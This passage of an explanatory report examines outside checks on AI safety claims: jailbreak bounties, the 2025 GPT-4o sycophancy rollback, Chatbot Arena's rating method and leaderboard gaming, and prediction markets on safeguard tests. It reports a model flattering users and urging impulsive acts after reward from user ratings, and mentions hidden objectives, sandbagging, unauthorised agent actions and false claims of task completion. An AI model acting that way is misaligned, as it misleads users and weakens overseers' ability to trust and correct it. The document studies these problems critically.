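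The main objection is that criminals will call themselves researchers. This is a problem for the technical protection, since a developer has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will do with the answers. Vetting people in advance would help, but it would keep out the unknown amateur who sometimes finds what professionals miss. The legal protection is much easier to defend, because a promise not to sue honest testers wouldn't cover someone who used the answers to do harm.

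*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and other colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at each developer that accept reports on a wide range of flaws, and a shared centre that passes each report to everyone it concerns. Gray Swan's contest provides a strong argument for the shared centre, because attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too. A jailbreak that a tester reports privately to Anthropic may therefore also matter to Google and to companies that build products on either developer's models, but under an ordinary bounty only Anthropic would learn of it.

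A shared centre's collection of working attacks on many companies' models would be worth stealing, and a report sent to dozens of companies would be more likely to leak before all of them had fixed the fault. Security researchers handle a similar problem with ordinary software by giving companies a fixed time to repair a flaw before publishing it. AI developers can often adjust a filter within days, but the underlying weakness may survive in a slightly different form, so it's harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed and the tester can disclose it.

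## Ratings by users: the GPT-4o update and Chatbot Arena

Unlike people who enter a bug bounty, most users want help from a model and aren't trying to make it fail. But they also judge models when they press a thumbs-up button, choose between two answers or complain in public. Developers collect huge numbers of these button presses and choices and use them to train and compare models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o partly because of ratings like these, then withdrew it within days.

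### An update that users liked

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour, called sycophancy, matters more in a product that people consult about their health or marriage than in one that only writes code.

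By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update before release, and most of the results were good. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, including those about behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing a small number of users who had the update with people who had the old version, and the users with the update seemed to like it.

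The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because real users had approved of it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Users' approval had also shaped the model during training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both explanations are plausible,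 but they are the company's own early assessment.

The A/B test used the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as one of its measures. A model that had learned in training to win approval through flattery would therefore do well in the test by flattering users. The test could show that the training had worked, but it was a poor check on whether OpenAI had trained the model to do the right thing.

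### Why complaints worked better

By the end of April the flattery was a big story. The blogger Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had contacted him about it, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) covered the withdrawal. OpenAI says it was monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, so public complaints may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal. Still, the fault became obvious within about three days of the release, which the ratings had supported.

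People usually rate an answer by whether they liked it. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up, and can't see that the model has praised everyone else's plan too. People who post their conversations can compare them and notice this. Complaints also come with a reason, while a thumbs-down could mean that the answer was false, rude or too long.

A larger crowd is much more likely to discover a rare fault, but its average rating is no more likely to reveal it. Suppose one user in a million notices a dangerous fault and reports it. A trial with 10,000 users would have about a 1% chance of producing even one report, while 500 million users would produce about 500. The average rating would hardly move in either case, because one unhappy user in a million has almost no effect on it.

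Someone still has to pick out those 500 reports from the other complaints, many of which are wrong. Users often say a model has got worse when nobody has changed it, and the best evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena.

### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that academic researchers launched in 2023. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By May 2026 it had collected more than five million votes, according to Arena. Developers often cite its rankings when they release a model.

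A simple win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site uses the Bradley-Terry model instead. It gives each AI model a score $\xi$ and assumes that

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\xi_B-\xi_A}}.$$

The site finds the scores that best fit all the votes. If A beats B in 75% of votes, the gap between their scores is about 1.1. If B also beats C in 75% of votes, the gap between A and C is about 2.2, so A should beat C about 90% of the time, even if no one has compared them directly. The site then converts the scores to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, a step that Arena calls purely cosmetic. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

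Chiang and colleagues also checked the quality of the votes by having Berkeley graduate students judge 160 of the contests again. These experts didn't know which models had written the answers, and they used search engines to check the facts. The unpaid users agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of cases, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (79% to 90%). The researchers attributed the gap mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Users picked the same winner as the experts between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, Llama 2 13B, but by a smaller margin. They preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 87% and 89% of the time.

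Voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of unaltered models from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged about 17% overall, and it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair. Across fourteen pairs that voters compared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. It also rose when the same voter judged the same pair again, so the arrival of fussier voters can't fully explain the increase.

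The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People became harder to please but kept preferring the same models. A ranking is therefore more stable than a statement such as "80% of users find this model acceptable", which could become false even if the model didn't change. But a ranking only compares models with each other, so it doesn't show whether even the best one is safe, which is what people most need to know.

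### Meta's 27 private variants

In April 2025, a high-profile Chatbot Arena entry for Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, turned out not to be the version people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the public version and promised to change their rules.

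Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that the problem went much further. Using data on two million contests and 243 models, the researchers found that 27 unreleased variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic labs had competed under false names from January to March 2025. A developer could test many variants this way, release the one with the best score and never disclose the others.

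They also found that the largest companies received far more data from the site. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30% between them. Training on this data can improve a model's results on the Arena. The researchers trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. On a fixed set of Arena requests, their win rates against another small model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, which suggests that the improvement was mostly specific to the Arena.

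Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this, and said they began the study because the site seemed to be showing their model to few users.

Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine. It also pointed out, correctly, that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored the training experiment. The size of the gain may therefore not carry over to real votes, though rankings on that set of requests usually match the site's own closely. The operators also defended private testing in principle. According to The Decoder, they said it's a good thing if testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people.

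### The best of 27 scores

The two sides disagreed most about how much a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. Neither figure is much use, because both come from simulations, and the Arena objected that the results depend on how much variation the researchers put in.

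It is easy to work out a simple case. Suppose that a developer tests $n$ variants that are all equally good, with a true score of $\mu$. Each measured score includes an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score is then on average

$$\mu+\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the chance of a value below $z$. For $n=27$ the integral is about 2.0, so the best score is on average two standard deviations too high. Any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of doing that well by luck, but there is about a 46% chance that at least one of the 27 will.

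Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, which gives a rough estimate of $\sigma$. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high. A 21-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of votes, but it can change a model's position in a crowded ranking. In the experiment, four other models ranked between the two copies, which were 17 points apart.

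The Arena replied, correctly, that the difference between the two scores was within the expected noise. But a developer takes advantage of that noise when it publishes only the higher score.

The Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so this implies a standard deviation of roughly 5 points. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. The two sides' evidence therefore conflicts less than their rhetoric suggests. For a developer that tests dozens of variants, a gain of 10 to 20 points seems more likely than one of 100.

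Nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows how the 27 variants scored, or whether Meta chose its entry by picking the highest scorer. The variants probably differed in quality. If so, some of the winner's lead would be real, and Meta would have found a model that people liked more.

The Arena considers this a benefit, and for many purposes it is. It also resembles what went wrong with GPT-4o. New votes will gradually remove the part of a high score that came from luck, but not the part that came from flattery, because new voters like flattery too.

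### Changes to the rules

By September 2025 LMArena, as the site was then called, had a policy of labelling a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after release (LMArena, 2025). The new votes help correct the score, but slowly. If the site combines old and new votes, a 21-point error falls to about 10 points once there are as many new votes as old ones.

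Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, fix several other problems. The site keeps a public list of retired models. It typically gives public models an equal chance of appearing, whereas the September 2025 policy favoured those with higher scores. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one rated.

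But the site hasn't adopted the most important recommendations from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private score and set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. Developers may still test many variants and see the results in private. The site has also had more reason to please developers since September 2025, when it began selling evaluations to them and other companies (LMArena, 2025).

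### When a crowd is accurate

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why a crowd can be more accurate than its members. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters makes it less accurate still. So the members of a crowd need to judge independently, know enough to do better than chance, and have something to observe.

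Chatbot Arena protects independence fairly well by hiding the models' names. An organised group could still try to recognise a model by its style and vote for it. Chiang and colleagues tested a method for spotting unusual voters, which caught 13 of 25 suspicious users and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal ones. The suspicious users did things like type "hi" a hundred times, so a careful cheat would presumably be harder to catch.

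Voters can also make the same mistake without communicating. Most people like to be told they are right, so flattery pushes their ratings in the same direction, and millions of ratings may contain little more information about flattery than a few hundred. Claims that a model doesn't flatter or manipulate its users therefore fail the independence condition, even though users can see the evidence.

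Users know too little to check some other claims. They can judge whether a model refuses harmless requests or insults them in their own language. But many will miss a wrong dose in a confident medical answer, and very few could tell whether instructions for making a pathogen would work. Paying testers, as in a bug bounty, can bring in some of the missing expertise. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety.

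Users can't judge a claim if a failure would leave no sign in the answers they see. A model with a hidden objective may give excellent answers, and one that underperforms in a test of dangerous abilities may seem normal to someone using it to plan a holiday. Nothing in a chat window shows whether a developer read its test transcripts or protected the model from theft. Users therefore can't check most of the claims that developers' internal tests and outside auditors deal with, including nearly all claims about procedures.

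The Arena has started to use evidence other than votes. Since June 2026 it has ranked AI agents partly on what happens when people use them for real work. In October, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added an Alignment Index, which checks for faults such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely presenting a task as complete. This is a sensible change, because users often wouldn't notice these faults. But measures of behaviour can reward the wrong thing too. Until September, the site scored how well an agent responds to correction only by whether it fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit.

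## Prediction markets: from scientific replications to AI safety claims

Prediction markets rely on the fact that people lose money when they bet on a wrong prediction, unlike voters on Chatbot Arena, who lose nothing by choosing the wrong answer. This gives bettors a good reason to think harder or to stay out of questions they know little about. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price can be read as the probability of the event.

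Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 50% chance. The contract is worth 50 cents on average to that trader, who buys it and pushes the price up. Traders who think 30 cents is too much sell and push it down. The price settles when neither side wants to trade any more, and it then reflects what all of them believe, weighted by how much money each is willing to risk. One rich, overconfident trader can therefore count for more than ten well-informed people with little to spend, which is one reason not to read a price too literally.

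### A market that needs only one trader

Few people will want to bet on a narrow technical claim, and those who do may find nobody to trade with. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, point out that people in such a market also have a reason not to make offers, since an offer reveals what they know and probably won't lead to a trade.

The economist Robin Hanson's solution is software that always offers to buy and sell, with a sponsor who covers its losses. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this a market scoring rule. For a question with two possible answers, the logarithmic version uses the cost function

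$$C=b\ln\left(e^{x/b}+e^{y/b}\right),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the numbers of Yes and No shares sold so far, and $b$ is a number that the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the difference between $C$ after the trade and $C$ before it. The current price of a Yes share is

$$p=\frac{e^{x/b}}{e^{x/b}+e^{y/b}}.$$

Before anyone trades, $x$ and $y$ are zero and the price is $0.50. Suppose that $b$ is 100 and the first trader believes the chance of Yes is 80%. To raise the price to $0.80, the trader has to buy $100\ln 4$, or 138.6, Yes shares, which cost $100\ln 5-100\ln 2$, or $91.60. If the answer is Yes, the trader makes $47, and if it is No, the trader loses the $91.60. If the 80% is right, the trader makes about $19 on average. Buying more or fewer shares would lower that average, so traders maximize their expected profit by moving the price to the probability they believe.

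The sponsor in effect pays for information through its losses, which are largest if traders push the price almost all the way to the correct answer. Even then, the loss can't exceed $b\ln 2$, or $69.30, however many people trade. A larger $b$ makes the price harder to move and gives people with good information more to gain, but it also raises the sponsor's maximum loss.

### Betting on psychology experiments

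The closest tests of prediction markets as a way to check claims come from science. Researchers can check a published finding by replicating it, that is, by repeating the study with new data. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) set up markets on whether 44 findings from three leading psychology journals would replicate, shortly before other teams repeated the studies.

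The traders were psychology researchers, from graduate students to professors. The first round, in 2012, had 47 traders and the second, in 2014, had 45. Each received $100 to trade with. A contract paid $1 if the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Traders could read about the original study and the replication plan, but they could not bet on a replication they were helping to run. Each market stayed open for two weeks and had 27 traders on average.

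Researchers finished 41 of the replications in time, and 16 succeeded. If a final price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41, or 71%. Participants had also estimated the probabilities in a survey before trading began. The survey average was right about 23 of 40 findings, or 58%, which is not clearly better than chance. Giving more weight to people who considered themselves experts lowered this to 50%.

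In 2018 Camerer and colleagues published a similar test with 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, 13 of which replicated. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) called the people betting in these markets "very accurate". The markets were right about 18 of the 21 experiments, but so was the survey average.

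*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these two projects with two others, for a total of 103 findings. The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The markets' probabilities were slightly closer to the actual outcomes, and that difference was statistically significant. About 65% of the markets' eventual reduction in error came in the first hour of trading.

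The pooled results show roughly how well a market would work as a checker. About half of the 103 findings failed to replicate. The markets gave 31 findings less than an even chance of replicating, and only three of those did. The markets therefore caught a little over half of the false claims and wrongly rejected about 6% of the true ones, much like the invented checker described earlier, which caught 60% and wrongly rejected 5%. About a third of the findings the markets passed were false. The surveys caught less than 40% of the false claims, so the markets' advantage was mostly in spotting bad findings.

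However, traders overestimated how often findings would replicate. The average final price was 63 cents, although only 49% of the findings replicated. Some replications may have failed because they were too small to detect a real effect, but a market on safety claims with the same bias would give false assurance.

### Results that are less encouraging

A simple rule based on p-values would have done as well as these markets. Most studies of this kind report a p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. In the pooled data, about 74% of the findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Someone who bet on every finding in the first group and against all the others would have been right about 73% of the time. The traders could look up the original p-values, so it isn't clear how much their own judgement added.

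*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives more reason for doubt. Replications were large enough to judge 29 claims from preprints, which are papers released before peer review. The market's starting prices, based on p-values, were right for 76% of the claims. Its final prices were right for 69%, and a survey was right for 72%. The drop from starting to final prices amounts to only two claims, so trading may not have made the forecasts worse, but it didn't improve them.

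*Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes markets on a research programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. According to Marcoci and colleagues, the market and a survey were each right about only half of the programme's 22 tests. The tests checked whether an established theory would hold in a new setting, rather than whether an earlier result would replicate. A market on AI safety would have to predict something closer to this, because a safeguard that worked on one model may fail on the next.

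Group discussion may also provide most of the benefit without any trading. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people discussed 25 claims in organised groups and correctly predicted the replication results for 84% of them. Markets on the projects the claims came from had been right between 71% and 86% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the groups, because all 25 claims had been through large replications, whose results are probably easier to predict.

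Sponsors cannot yet use software to make up for a lack of human traders. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims replicated in a much larger project, and the University of Virginia's *UVA-Led Global Research Team Aims to Understand What Makes Research Findings Credible* describes human experts as "fairly good" at predicting such results. But *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated forecasters, including "synthetic" markets in which computer programs trade with one another, failed to distinguish claims that would replicate from those that wouldn't. Newer AI models might do better.

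### Forecasts about AI

AI forecasters have less history to go on than psychologists, who have seen many findings replicate or fail to replicate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) estimated when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so in July 2025. The experts had given this about a 9% chance of happening so soon, and the superforecasters about 2%.

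That was a panel, not a market, and one surprise doesn't prove that forecasters are bad at judging AI. But both groups underestimated AI, which is the more dangerous mistake because people who make it will be too ready to believe a developer that says its model lacks some dangerous ability.

The best-documented bets on AI companies are about launch dates and who runs OpenAI, which anyone can settle from a press release. A contract on whether a safeguard holds is much harder to write.

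### A contract on a safeguard

"Model M is safe" is useless as a contract because nobody could say exactly when it had turned out to be false. "The developer has no serious incident in 2027" is only a little better. Traders could argue about most of the 80 or more times that OpenAI lost control of its agents. A usable contract has to name a test, a threshold, a date and someone to decide the result. For an invented Model M, using FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak, it might read:

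> A named laboratory will spend at least 1,000 hours between 1 March and 31 May 2027 attacking the version of Model M that ordinary customers can buy. This contract pays $1 if the laboratory finds one method that gets harmful answers to at least 54 of 72 requests about cyberattacks. The laboratory must choose the requests before trading opens and keep them secret. The contract pays nothing if the laboratory completes the 1,000 hours without finding such a method. If it can't complete them, traders get their money back. The laboratory will publish its decision by 14 June 2027.

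Without a minimum number of hours, the contract could resolve to No just because nobody had looked. The refund prevents a developer from winning by refusing access. But it also lets a developer that has bet on No withdraw the model and recover its money if the test is going badly.

The wording also allows for mistakes in judging which answers are harmful. If the laboratory's judges overlooked as many real jailbreaks as FAR.AI's did, a method that should count as universal could miss the threshold. Traders would then be betting partly on the judges' mistakes. A more established measurement wouldn't necessarily help. A contract on whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon exceeded 24 hours would have depended on how METR counted cheating.

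Even with perfect judges, the price would estimate the chance that the laboratory finds a universal jailbreak, which is lower than the chance that one exists. Suppose the laboratory never raises a false alarm. If the chance that a universal jailbreak exists is $q$ and the laboratory finds a share $c$ of such jailbreaks, the price should be about $cq$. A price of 18 cents could mean a 20% chance that one exists and a laboratory that finds 90% of them, or a 50% chance that one exists and a laboratory that finds only 36%.

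Dreber and colleagues had a similar problem, because a finding can be true and still fail to replicate. They could correct for this because they knew how likely each replication was to detect a real effect. They estimated that the typical finding had a 56% chance of being true after the original study. Nobody can yet make this correction for an AI evaluator, since $c$ is unknown.

This also means a market can't make up for a captured evaluator. If traders expect the laboratory to be lenient with the developer, they will bet on No, and the price will fall even though the model is as dangerous as before. A reader who doesn't know why the price fell might take it as evidence that the model is safer.

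### Long waits and expensive evidence

The contract settles within months, but many of the most important safety claims are about unlikely disasters over many years. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a disaster happens in the next ten years costs 5 cents, and the true probability is 1%. A trader could buy No shares at 95 cents and expect to receive 99 cents, a return of about 4% over the decade. In a savings account at 5% a year, the same money would grow by 63%. Hardly anyone would bother to correct the price, so it could stay five times too high. A market can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money traders have committed, but it still couldn't pay the winners of a bet on human extinction.

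A shorter contract may also fail to attract informed traders. Suppose a specialist could study Model M for ten hours, time worth $1,000, and then confidently move the price from 50 to 80 cents. With $b=100$, the specialist would expect to make only $19, too little to justify the work. To make it worthwhile, the sponsor would have to raise $b$ to about 5,200 and risk losing up to $3,600. That is still far less than a basic audit, which costs $300,000 or more.

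A market can be a cheap way to collect what people already know, but it's a poor way to pay for evidence that doesn't exist until someone runs expensive tests. If producing that evidence cost $100,000, $b$ would have to be about 519,000, and the sponsor could lose $360,000, so the sponsor might as well hire an auditor.

Someone still has to run the test that decides the bet. Dreber and colleagues suggest opening markets on many claims and, after trading ends, randomly choosing a few to test. A regulator could open markets on 40 claims from a system card and test four. Traders would get refunds on the other 36, so the sponsor would have to offer ten times as much on each market to keep traders' expected profit the same as if every claim were tested, though it would pay out on only a tenth of the markets.

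A regulator might prefer to test the claims that traders trust least. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a project that used market prices to select which studies to replicate. The prices correlated at 0.90 with survey results, so a survey would have ranked the studies very similarly. Using prices to choose tests would also let an AI developer cheat. It could buy shares in its weakest claim until the price was high enough to avoid a test, then get its money back because no test took place. To prevent this, every claim would need some chance of being tested, whatever its price.

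### What it costs to fake a price

A developer about to launch a model or raise money has a reason to make a market look reassuring. Suppose informed traders have put an 80% chance on the laboratory breaking Model M. With $b=100$, the developer could push this down to 20% by buying 277 No shares for about $139. If the traders were right, its expected loss would be about $83. With $b=100{,}000$, the expected loss would be about $83,000, which is very little for a company that hopes to raise billions of dollars.

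The usual reply is that manipulation attracts people who correct it. Anyone who knew the true chance was 80% could buy Yes shares at the artificially low price and expect to make the same $83,000 by pushing it back up. This argument is strong when many people have good information and enough money to act on it. In a market with few traders, most of whom have seen only the system card, a false price could easily last for the few days around a launch. Traders might even mistake the developer's bets for inside knowledge and follow them.

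### Traders who already know the answer

The psychologists had access to the main evidence about the studies they were betting on. An AI developer holds most of the evidence about its safety claims, so the best-informed traders would be its own staff and the evaluators it gives access to. They usually have to keep what they know confidential.

Some AI company staff may have traded on it anyway. In February 2026, OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The great insider trading reckoning reportedly hits OpenAI*, which cites Wired. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes Wired's report that the data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 positions on OpenAI events since March 2023 as suspected insider trades.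 The positions were in 60 accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets.

Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. It also reports that another new account made more than $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return after OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023.

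Unusual Whales looked for signs such as new accounts and unusually large bets. A search for these signs across years of trading records will also turn up outsiders who were merely lucky, so the 77 positions are not 77 proven leaks. But 13 new accounts making such large bets just before a launch is unlikely to be luck.

Some people welcome trading by insiders because it makes prices more accurate. Gizmodo reports that the platforms value insiders as a source of "signal". In Hanson's market, an employee certain that a safeguard would fail could push the price from 50 cents almost to $1 and make up to $69 with $b=100$, or about $69,000 with $b=100{,}000$. The sponsor would in effect be paying a whistleblower who didn't have to hand over any documents. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, some employees might find trading easier than talking to METR.

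The timing of the browser bets weakens this argument. An accurate price a few hours before an announcement helps hardly anyone except the person who placed the bet. An employee might know about a weak safeguard for months. Trading early would be much more useful to the public, but waiting until the last moment reduces the employee's risk of getting caught and ties up their money for less time.

Insiders can also drive other traders away. On an exchange without a sponsor, insiders' profits come from other traders, who will leave if they keep losing to people who already know the answer. The market then loses the information those traders had.

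Some insiders can change the outcome, which is a more serious danger. An engineer who had bet that a model would be jailbroken could quietly weaken a filter, and an evaluator who had bet that it wouldn't be could stop looking for jailbreaks. The ban on trading by people involved in a replication would therefore be even more important for AI, where one laboratory's decision might settle a bet worth far more than $100.

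A price can also reveal information that should stay secret. In April 2026, American prosecutors charged an Army sergeant with using classified information about a military operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 from 13 Polymarket trades, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). In *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, Landymore (2026) describes such trading as a way of broadcasting secrets to the world. If the price of the Model M contract suddenly jumped to 95 cents, criminals would learn that a working jailbreak probably existed, perhaps before the developer had fixed it.

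Platforms do punish some insiders. Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years over about $4,000 of suspiciously successful trades (Fortune, 2026). In October it was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary*, 2026). Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, 2026).

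He has a point, since a suspicious bet leaves a record and a leak in a private conversation usually doesn't. But the record is less useful if nobody knows who placed the bet, and traders on Polymarket's public ledger use pseudonyms. *ForesightFlow* (2026) argues that easy access, public records and pseudonyms help these markets gather information but also make it unusually easy to trade on secrets.

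A regulator or auditor could get some of the same information by privately asking a developer's staff how likely each safety claim is to fail a test. Surveys did almost as well as markets in the replication studies, and a private survey wouldn't tip off attackers. With no money at stake, employees would have less incentive to answer carefully, but they couldn't profit by making a safeguard fail.
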